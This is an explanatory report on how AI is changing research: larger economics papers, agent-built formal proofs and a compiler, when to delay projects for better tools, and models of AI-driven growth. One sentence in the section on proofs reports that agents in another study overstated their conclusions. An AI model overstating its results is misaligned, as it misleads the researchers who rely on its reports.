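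Whether cheaper research leads to larger projects could depend on how institutions reward it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) draws on the economic theory that rewards for measurable output divert effort from contributions that are harder to measure. It also cites an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. Under those conditions, scientists might use the time AI saves to write more proposals that reviewers already know how to judge.

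AI reviewers could strengthen that preference. In Kuhle's model, an AI favours papers that agree with its own answer, so when that answer is wrong, it rejects the work most likely to correct it. Funders could counter this by paying for follow-up work or setting aside money for risky projects. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that stronger and longer protection of inventions may encourage companies to do more radical research. That protection could also delay rivals who want to build on those inventions.

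## Evidence on whether projects are becoming larger or more ambitious

There is now some evidence of how researchers respond when AI reduces the effort their work takes. This evidence is stronger on scope than on ambition, because a study's pages, assistants and analyses are easy to count, but few people record how likely a project was to fail when it began.

### Economics papers

Economists usually thank their research assistants in a paper's acknowledgements, so working papers record help from junior researchers who are not listed as authors. Fourie collected 56,585 working-paper records from 24 series, covering January 2015 to October 2026, and searched them for statements that the authors had used generative AI.

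Well-funded economists might both use more AI and employ more assistants, so Fourie compared papers by the same economist issued since 2023. Papers that disclosed AI use credited 0.548 more named assistants than the same economist's other papers, a large difference given that papers without a disclosure credited 0.83 on average. Papers with a disclosure were also 5.35 pages longer, about a tenth of the average length of 52.4 pages.

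The differences came from papers whose authors used AI for the research itself.

| Compared with the same economist's papers without a disclosure | AI used for coding, data or analysis | AI used only for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Named assistants | 0.68 more | 0.10 fewer |
| Total pages | 6.7 more | 0.8 more |
| Appendix pages | 5.0 more | 2.2 fewer |

None of the differences for writing is statistically significant, though few papers reported using AI for writing alone. This matches Fourie's model, in which making coding and data work easier leads to wider studies but making polishing easier does not. About three quarters of the extra pages in papers that used AI for research were in appendices, where economists put additional checks and notes on their data. Such pages add to a paper's scope, but they support its main claim rather than making it bolder.

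The main weakness of this evidence is that authors choose whether to disclose AI use, and some who disclosed nothing must also have used it. Authors who keep careful records may list both their software and their assistants, which would create a correlation between disclosed AI use and credited assistants even if AI had changed nothing. The table is evidence against that explanation, because authors who disclosed AI help with writing were just as open but credited no more assistants.

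A simpler explanation, and one harder to dismiss, is that larger studies are more likely to disclose AI use, rather than that AI makes studies larger. An economist may use AI on a large empirical study but not on a short note, or may mention AI only when it did a lot of the work. The evidence also rests on few sources. Fourie calculates that the variation in disclosure is equivalent to only about 3.3 equally informative series. Leaving out papers with more than eight assistants shrinks the difference in the number of assistants by about two fifths.

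Economics as a whole shows no obvious change. In the 23 series run by institutions, the share of papers crediting any assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI rose from zero to about one in six. This is a weak test because the expected effect is small. Papers with a disclosure were about 6.6 percentage points more likely to credit an assistant, so if they make up a sixth of all papers, the overall share should rise by only about one point.

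Studies of team size have produced conflicting results. Fourie cites one that links AI-like prose to smaller author teams and another that finds larger teams on AI grant proposals.

### Very large proofs

The clearest increase in scale is in mathematics. Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof if they first rewrite it in a language such as Lean, which requires every step to follow from the axioms or from results already checked. Rewriting is slow because published proofs skip steps and rely on centuries of earlier work. The mathematician Floris van Doorn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a single textbook page takes several days or even weeks, even when the computer already has all the definitions.

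The classification of finite simple groups is probably the longest proof that people have written. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that the list of them is complete fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. At a week per page, one person would need about 300 years to rewrite it so that a computer could check it.

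Nobody seems to have planned to formalize the proof of the classification of finite simple groups by hand. In *The state of finite simple groups*, an online discussion among Lean users, Wu (2024) suggested that even a newer version of the proof, at about 5,000 pages, might be too ambitious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that the proof's length made it "hopeless" for people but a good challenge for AI. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reported that mathematicians had already spent many years writing the newer version and were only part of the way through.

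Less than two years after Buzzard's remark, the start-up Axiom Math finished the formalization in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean code. The work uncovered 34 significant problems in the published arguments. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a key claim in a 1986 proof was false, and that a new theorem, proved with help from two experts on the classification, filled the gap.

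The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem can be compared with a human plan for the same task. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) describes a five-year project to put a modern proof into Lean, for which Buzzard had a £1 million grant. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed a checked proof in 11 days. Anthropic reports that it took 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional instructions from a person. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that the agents' output would have cost about $300,000 at list prices.

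The eleven days and the five years are not directly comparable because the two projects had different goals. The agents followed an older version of the proof. Buzzard had also promised to add reusable mathematics to Mathlib, the main Lean library, and to write a guide to the modern proof for human readers. Mathlib cannot currently take in the agents' code because it does not accept reviews by AI, its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, and more than 600 submissions are already waiting for them.

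Checking a known proof increases a project's scope far more than its ambition. According to The Next Web, Buzzard puts the chance that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9%, says most number theorists have no doubt about it, and wrote that the agents' version "adds nothing" to the mathematics. The work could still have failed. Axiom's agents have also translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work, into about 16 million lines of Lean. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company's head admits that her team did not know whether it would work.

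OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was ambitious as well as large. Whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been an open question for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI's agents proved in September 2026 that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and that another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. The agents' work adds up to about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work for a single agent. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

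### Why proofs suit large teams of agents

A large team needs work that it can divide, and proofs are unusually easy to divide. Each intermediate theorem is an exact statement, so an agent can use it in later parts of the proof before another agent has proved it, which keeps the critical path short. Huxiu reports that Axiom's system split the classification into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

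The agents still need a way to coordinate. Anthropic reports that its first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, helped build. The platform maps all the statements and their dependencies, so agents can see what to prove next. It also describes each statement in ordinary language, which helps agents find and reuse one another's work.

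Automatic checking matters at least as much, because even infrequent errors normally add up over a long job. Lean immediately flags a failed step so the agent can try again. Mistakes therefore don't build up, and a failed attempt uses only computing power. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such check on their research papers, which may be why they abandoned good hypotheses and overstated their conclusions.

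In Fourie's model, the cost of human judgement stops a study from growing indefinitely. Lean removes most of that cost for proofs, which may explain why these projects have become so large. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. In the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he says a printed proof would be far too long for anyone to check.

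Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what its author intended. This check takes little work for a famous theorem. After OpenAI's model answered a question in theoretical physics in October, however, five physicists had to examine whether the code matched the problem. They approved it two weeks after the announcement, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

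### Software and engineering

Programs share some of the advantages of proofs, because a computer can test them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

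Carlini's C compiler was a large project for one researcher supervising agents, but not an especially original one, since programmers have been writing C compilers for about 50 years. Carlini chose the task as a stress test, so it is evidence of what agents can do but doesn't show what engineers choose to build when they have them.

OpenAI's team got three extra AI models running on its Jalapeño chip, which is closer to an ordinary decision about scope. But the extra work was in software, so it isn't evidence that AI led OpenAI to design a larger chip.

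Physical projects should grow less, because every additional part costs money to make and test. In the earlier example from Fourie's model, one unit of scope costs 3 and the best scope is 1.61. If AI removed that entire cost, the best scope would rise by 87%. But if 2.5 of the 3 went to building and testing, and AI removed only the remaining 0.5 for desk work, the best scope would rise by about 12%, to 1.79.

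Scope has therefore grown enormously in a few projects that run entirely on computers and have an automatic test of success. AI companies carried out most of the largest ones, partly to show what their models could do, so these projects are a poor guide to ordinary research. Smaller groups can do some of this work, though. Anthropic reports that agents running on three personal subscriptions checked a well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days. For everyday research, the best estimate comes from Fourie's study of economics papers, in which papers that used AI were a tenth longer. Part of that difference probably reflects which papers economists use AI for.

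### New combinations and new ideas

Studies of ambition mostly measure novelty, or how far a paper departs from earlier work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compares about 698,000 papers that used AI with 430,000 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024. It looks for papers that cite an unusual mix of journals, and for papers that introduce a phrase that later work reuses.

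After adjusting for field, year, team size and other differences, they found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth of their field for unusual mixtures and 5.0 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. Papers that applied an existing AI model had the largest advantage in mixtures, at 19.1 points, but only a 2.3-point advantage in new phrases. Where scientists had adapted a model to their own problem, the advantages were 12.0 points in mixtures and 10.2 points in new phrases.

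The result for unusual mixtures probably makes papers that use AI look more novel than they are, because a biologist who uses a neural network is likely to cite computer-science journals alongside biology journals even if the biological question is routine. New phrases are better evidence of new ideas, although some will just be names for new methods. The advantage for AI papers on this measure also depends on the adjustments Ding and colleagues made. Before those adjustments, papers without AI were slightly more likely to introduce a new phrase.

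These results are compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics, because many scientists can bring computer science methods into their own fields and still concentrate on the same questions.

Comparing research before and after a new tool appears gives better evidence of cause. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hill and Stein, which found that after AlphaFold2 made predicted protein structures widely available, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. AI therefore drew scientists towards less explored subjects, though these projects may not have been riskier, since a predicted structure makes a protein easier to study. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite research on drug companies, which found that AI speeds up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty.

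Grant proposals provide some evidence against growing ambition. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues of proposals to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Proposals written with AI assistance were more likely to win funding but tended to differ less from earlier research. Proposals are useful for studying ambition because they describe what scientists intend to do before they know whether it will work. But the study doesn't establish that AI made their plans more cautious. Scientists with conventional plans may be more willing to use AI, and AI-assisted text may sound familiar even when the plan is new.

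The two studies also concern different uses of AI. Most of the papers that Ding and colleagues examined used machine learning as a research method, while the NIH study is about using AI to help prepare proposals. A scientist could use AI to write a safe proposal and then to analyse the data in an original way.

A high risk of failure is part of what makes a project ambitious, but published papers leave out most failures. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes is a rare case where the attempts behind a success were reported. According to Axios, OpenAI heard rumours that two of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set its new model to work on the remaining ones. International Business Times reports that the agents generated about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) across all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. More than half of the tokens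 therefore went to other problems, including a related fluids problem that the agents also solved.

Few mathematicians could risk working on several such problems at once, because each could take up a whole career, whereas OpenAI could attempt several in days. This fits the argument that unlikely ideas become worth trying when attempts take less time, although rivalry seems to have mattered too. Two mathematicians had been working on closely related equations, and a dispute over credit followed.

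Some famous problems may also have required fewer new ideas than they seemed to. The physics question that OpenAI's model answered in October was whether Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If Witten is right, the main obstacle was a shortage of people able and willing to do very long and complicated work, which AI agents can do. The other half of the problem, known as the mass gap, has no similar groundwork, and Witten guesses that its solution is "pretty far off".

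In mathematics, AI has already led at least one company to attempt and reach goals that most people would have considered unrealistic. There is no comparable evidence of greater ambition in the rest of science. The AlphaFold2 study suggests that research moved towards neglected subjects, while the NIH study suggests that it moved towards familiar ones. Nearly all the papers in Ding and colleagues' study predate capable agents. Records of the projects that laboratories start and abandon would test for ambition more directly than published papers do, since greater ambition should bring more failures as well as more surprising successes.

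## When to start a long project while tools keep improving

Kevin Buzzard was about two years into his five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem when AI agents produced a formal proof in 11 days. A team that had waited until then to start could have finished years before his planned end date. Buzzard had told Science News that within five years some tool might do the job quickly (*Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*).

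When better tools are on the way, a project that starts later can finish first. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the size of the job, how quickly the tools improve and whether the project can change tools partway through.

### The wait calculation

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered an astronomer with a fixed budget and a very long calculation to run. The paper is partly a joke, and a footnote says it took two days to write, but the arithmetic is sound. It assumes that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months. An astronomer who waits s months before buying a computer will finish after

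finish time = s + N ÷ 2^(s/18)

Here N is the number of months the calculation would take on a computer bought today. Waiting adds to the first term but shrinks the second. The two effects balance at

best wait = T × ln(N ÷ T), where T = 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months

A calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's computers should start at once, because waiting for faster ones would only delay the result. If it would take 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year. It would then finish 38 months from now, about three months earlier than if it had started immediately. For any calculation worth delaying, the best time to start is when computers have become fast enough to complete it in 26 months.

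Andrew Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. He worried about an "incentive trap", in which nobody ever leaves because every crew expects a faster ship to overtake it. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, discusses an example in which a ship leaving now would take 12,000 years, but attainable speeds double every century. A ship that left 690 years from now could make the trip in 100 years, arriving 790 years from now.

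Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's figures of a 635-year wait followed by a 145-year interstellar journey, 780 years in all. A crew that left a century earlier would arrive about 50 years after one that waited the full 635 years. Kennedy's main point was that a best departure date exists. Waiting past that date adds more time than faster ships save, so it is irrational to wait forever.

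The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) used speed records from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe and found that speed doubled every 15 years, though he doesn't claim that this will continue. At that rate, the best wait in the same example falls from more than six centuries to about 137 years, followed by a 22-year journey.

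### Lock-in

Both calculations assume that a project has to keep the tools it starts with. A starship can't get a new engine on the way, and the astronomer can't upgrade because the budget is already spent.

Suppose a job would take ten years at today's speed, and new tools double in speed every two years. If the team must keep the tools it starts with, these are some of its choices.

| Wait before starting | Speed of tools at the start | Time spent working | Finish |
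|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 2 | 5 years | 7 years |
| 3.6 years | 3.5 | 2.9 years | 6.5 years |
| 6 years | 8 | 1.25 years | 7.25 years |

The best plan is to wait about 3.6 years and finish after about 6.5. But if the team can adopt better tools as they appear, its speed rises throughout the project. The amount of work it has done after t years, measured in years of work at today's speed, is then

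work done = 2.885 × (2^(t/2) − 1)

This reaches ten after about 4.3 years. The team should start now, because any work it does now is work it won't have to do later. If it waited 3.6 years, it would finish 5.6 years from now.

Upgrading tools even once helps a good deal. A team that starts now and upgrades only once, after about three and a half years, finishes 5.4 years from now. All this assumes that earlier work remains usable after an upgrade. If switching tools means starting over, the team is locked into its original tools, like the starship.

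AI companies face the same problem when they train models. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who wants to do the most computing by a fixed deadline. Starting later gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. If only the chips improve, the best training run lasts 3.6 years. The paper's other estimates depend on whether the developer can add new chips during the run.

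| What improves over time | Chips fixed at the start | New chips added during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months | 3.6 years |
| Chips, budgets and software | 6.5 months | 10.2 months |

A growing budget is a strong reason to delay a training run if the developer has to spend it all at the start, but that reason disappears if next year's money can buy chips for a run already in progress. Sevilla and colleagues assume that developers fix the training method at the beginning, so improving software still favours a later start and a shorter run. In a later update, Epoch AI put the limit on run length at about nine months when chips and software both improve, and estimated that the largest runs would reach it around 2027.

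### Which parts of an engineering project should wait

Waiting for better AI speeds up only the steps that AI can help with. Suppose a plant needs two years of design and then five years of construction, and only design gets faster, doubling in speed every two years. If the owner waits a year, design will take 1.4 years instead of two, but the plant will open after 7.4 years instead of seven. At this rate of progress, waiting can bring the opening forward only if the steps that AI speeds up would take more than 2.9 years when started now. Design would take only two, and the five years of construction don't count towards the threshold.

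Slow work that doesn't depend on the improving tools should usually start first. Imagine a climate study that needs four years of field measurements, followed by analysis that would take eight years at today's speed. If analysis tools double in speed every two years, a team that starts measuring now can choose its tools when the measurements are done, complete the analysis in two years, and finish the study in six. Starting the measurements a year later would delay the results by about five months.

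Engineers lose most from lock-in when they freeze a design early and build it slowly. If they finish a plant's control software before five years of construction, they miss five years of progress in the tools for writing it. At the rate above, those tools would become 5.7 times as fast. The engineers could instead decide early how the software will connect to the machinery and write most of the code near the end. This works only if the software won't force changes to the machinery.

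In a data centre, an early decision about one part can constrain another. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that future AI chips will need very different power and cooling, so he wanted to expand in steps and not "scale once and then be stuck with it".

Modular designs reduce this risk because they let an owner replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Flyvbjerg recommends modules for a different reason, that builders can repeat them. But standard connections can make a system more complicated or less efficient than one designed as a whole.

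An owner can also commit in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait. A full installation earns money immediately but captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the company learns how to use AI and can still decide against a full installation. The table gives the value of each choice, in arbitrary units, for one set of examples.

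| Expected level of AI next period (today = 1) | Share of improvement an installed system captures | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

With the slower progress, installing now beats a pilot if the system captures more than about 48% of the improvement. With the faster progress, the threshold rises to about 73%. Faster progress can therefore make AI more valuable and still weaken the case for committing to today's version.

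Uncertainty also favours keeping options open. If a project next year is equally likely to gain or lose $1 million, a company that can wait and see will take the gain and avoid the loss, averaging $500,000. If the stakes are $3 million either way, the average rises to $1.5 million. A company that has to commit today would average zero in both cases.

Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe real companies. The case for a pilot also depends on what the company learns from it. Knowing which data are reliable and how to check results will still be useful when the AI changes, but a polished demonstration built around one AI model may not be.

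### Reasons to start anyway

Progress may slow or stop. *Simulations* (2012), which gives a similar waiting rule for computer simulations, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Kennedy considered economic growth resilient in 2006, but in *The Wait Calculation* (2013) he acknowledged that social opposition could slow it. The table shows how long the ten-year job would take if progress fell short of expectations.

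| Plan | Speed keeps doubling | Speed doubles once, then stops | Speed never improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep the same tools | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Wait 3.6 years, then keep the same tools | 6.5 years | 8.6 years | 13.6 years |
| Start now, upgrade continuously | 4.3 years | 5.6 years | 10 years |

A team that can upgrade its tools during a project risks little by starting now, however AI develops. If it waits instead, it is relying on a forecast and will lose 3.6 years if that forecast is completely wrong.

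People also learn by starting. A reader of Centauri Dreams described running a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982. Decades later, a $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours. But if the reader hadn't written and tested the program in 1982, they would have learned nothing from it at the time.

Early work can help the tool that later surpasses it. Anthropic reports that its agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem built on Mathlib and on the Imperial College project that Buzzard leads. If Lean's users had all waited for better AI, the agents would have had less to build on, though nobody has measured how much longer the proof would have taken. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents' own failed attempts also supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

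The wait calculation assumes that tools improve whether or not anyone buys them. That is reasonable for one laboratory, whose purchases hardly affect the computer industry, but it fails if everyone waits, because sales pay for the next generation of machines. The same reader made this point about computers and argued that a starship engine would be an even harder case, since there may be no other industry that needs one.

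Kennedy, replying to readers on Centauri Dreams, argued that competition makes the calculation more important, because a group that leaves at the wrong time could arrive last. That is true when only the arrival counts, but a company that starts early may also win customers, collect data or influence technical standards before its product is complete. Tewari counts the loss of these advantages against waiting, which makes early installation more attractive.

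### Is anyone waiting?

There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 that firms or researchers have postponed projects because they expected better AI. Buzzard continued his project even though he thought a tool might overtake him.

*Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on studying stars through their vibrations, cites the 1999 calculation and repeats its advice against starting any computation that would take more than 26 months on current machines. This doesn't show that astronomers followed the advice, and AI developers seem not to have followed their own rule.

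*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a 2023 analysis, compared Sevilla and colleagues' model with data on 95 training runs. The longest had lasted six months, within most of the model's limits. But the average run used chips that were about two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Developers who timed their purchases carefully would have used newer ones. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said researchers gave little thought to delaying a run for better hardware, partly because improvements are hard to predict. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so a delay of a few months often gains nothing. An Epoch AI researcher who responded to the analysis still considered the upper limit sound, but thought developers mostly weigh further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

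The clearest recent case of waiting is Microsoft's pause of part of its data-centre expansion. eWeek's *Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)* reports that Nadella defended the decision partly as a way to avoid getting stuck with old hardware. He also didn't want to depend on one large customer, OpenAI. Semafor's *AI buildout is just cloud 2.0* adds that Microsoft was trying to match its building to demand, so that expensive chips would not sit idle while losing value. Expected improvements in hardware were only one of several motives. Meanwhile, OpenAI took business to Oracle, whose projected capacity, according to one of Nadella's interviewers, overtook Microsoft's.

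Tewari cites a broader study by Gandhi and colleagues (2026), which found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues interpret this as firms waiting for uncertainty to clear. Firms may also have cut back because they expected AI to reduce demand for what they sell. A fall in total investment also doesn't show which projects firms postponed, or whether they later resumed them with better tools.

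## Whether faster research would feed on itself

In the earlier examples about waiting, tools improved at a steady pace, but AI could change the pace itself. If better AI helps researchers build still better AI, tools might double in speed every two years, then every year, then every few months. AI could also speed up research once and have no further effect on the pace. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, which could be a one-time speedup or the start of a continuing acceleration.

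### When a burst of progress fades

Which path progress takes depends partly on φ, the exponent in Benjamin Jones's model for whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder. If Z is the level of technology, its percentage growth is

growth rate = constant × research effort × Z^(φ − 1)

With a fixed research effort, percentage growth stays constant if φ is 1, speeds up if φ is above 1, and slows down if φ is below 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, each discovery still makes the next one easier, but not by enough to keep the growth rate from falling.

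*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets φ at −2 for the US economy, based on work by Bloom and colleagues. At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the growth from a given research effort to an eighth of what it was.

Suppose technology grows by 1% a year because research effort rises just fast enough to sustain that rate. AI then causes a one-time tenfold increase in research effort, after which effort keeps rising at its old rate.

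| Time after the burst | Growth if φ = −2 | Growth if φ = 0 | Growth if φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 years | 4.4% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 5.4% | 10% |
| 20 years | 2.0% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 50 years | 1.3% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Eventual gain in technology | 2.2 times | 10 times | No limit |

If φ is −2, most of the acceleration is gone within ten years. The gain in technology is permanent, though, and leaves it 2.2 times as advanced as it would have been without AI.

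Past inventions seem to have worked this way. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes an article by Charles Jones. Electricity, antibiotics and computers did not change that long-run rate, even though some of them automated parts of research. The economy may have needed a series of such inventions just to keep growing at 2%, and AI could be the next one.

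AI could break the pattern if progress in AI kept adding to research effort. With φ at −2, growth accelerates when each 1% improvement in technology raises effective research effort by more than 3%. The supply of human researchers has never risen that much in response to better technology, but companies can add AI researchers by copying software.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest form of automation and use history to estimate the strength of this feedback. In their model, producing anything requires a fixed list of tasks, and either people or machines do each one. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, which corresponds to a bottleneck parameter of about −2.3. Slow tasks therefore limit output even more than in Benjamin Jones's main example, where the parameter is −1.

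A company automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. At that moment the company saves nothing, because the two costs are equal. It gains later, because machines improve faster than people do. Productivity growth is then

growth from people and other sources + machines' share of costs × machines' extra rate of improvement

For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.2% a year.

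Productivity growth has depended on using machines for new tasks as well as improving them, because machines' share of spending on a fixed set of tasks falls as they improve. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, machines' share of costs would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%, and the United States would have lost at least 87% of its private-business productivity growth. They assume that machines would have improved just as quickly, although inventors would probably have changed what they worked on.

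No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so the two economists relied on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, the tool listed essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, such as assembling an engine. It then estimated how far companies had automated each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Companies automated roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

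The historical result depends heavily on those estimates. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and automation may have contributed little. The result is less sensitive to the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, stopping automation would still have reduced growth by at least 57%. The numbers have also changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a February talk by the two economists, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

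### Infinite software

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asks what would happen if software suddenly became infinitely plentiful. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and he estimates that the country would be only about 2% richer. The formula behind this is

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive and σ is the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti also apply it to all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy.

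| What becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.9% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 19% more | 50% more | 238% more |

Computers are the best evidence that the elasticity is low. Their share of private-business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If the elasticity were above 1, cheaper computing should have led companies to spend a larger share of their money on it.

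These gains don't include what displaced workers would produce in other jobs. If AI did all cognitive work and everyone who used to do it moved to other tasks and was equally productive there, output would rise by 78% instead of 19%. Few office workers could quickly become electricians or nurses, so the gain in the first years would be much closer to 19%. The formula also leaves out anything people might invent with infinite software, and any feedback would come from those inventions.

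### Growth of 2.5%, or an explosion by 2060

Jones and Tonetti include that feedback by letting machines do research as well as production. In their model, new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output. Because society spends a fixed share of output on research, research spending also rises and produces more ideas.

They project this loop from two starting points. One continues the past trend in US private business, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

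| | Past patterns continue | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060 |

Income cannot become infinite, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until some limit outside the model stops it. Even in the fast projection, this takes decades, because the tasks still done by people limit production until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

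The economists summarise the loop's strength in a single number, F. Below 1, growth eventually settles at

long-run growth = population growth × F ÷ (1 − F)

If population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth is 1% a year when F is 0.5, 4% when it is 0.8 and 19% when it is 0.95. When F is 1 or more, growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. F is 0.95 in the slow projection and 2.06 in the fast one.

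The slow projection therefore approaches growth of 19% a year, but so gradually that incomes hardly depart from their current trend this century. A slightly higher automation rate would push F above 1 without making much difference for decades. Whether growth would eventually explode is thus a poor guide to growth during the lifetime of any project now being planned.

Tasks that machines can never do would also affect growth only in the distant future. If 3% of tasks always needed a person, growth in the slow projection would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their work. For the next 75 years, however, growth would look the same as if machines eventually did everything.

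The fast projection has since been raised, according to the blog Bayesian Investor, with growth reaching 13% by 2040. The blogger still considers this too slow and expects at least 30%. The blogger argues that earlier machines each did a single job, while AI can apply what it learns to new work, and that the data behind the model end too early to show this, between 2017 and 2023. The blogger also expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour around 2030, whereas Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings and caring for patients with dementia for several decades.

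The blogger accepts the model but disputes the automation rate. This is a fair challenge, since no historical average can show how quickly a new kind of machine will spread. But the forecast for physical work relies mostly on progress in cognitive work, which does not guarantee success at physical tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to their views on bottlenecks.

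### Feedback between industries

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, trace how progress spreads from one industry to another. Better AI helps engineers design better chips, and better chips make AI cheaper to run. Both raise the economy's output, some of which pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. This requires that a dollar spent on running AI eventually produce more than a dollar of output.

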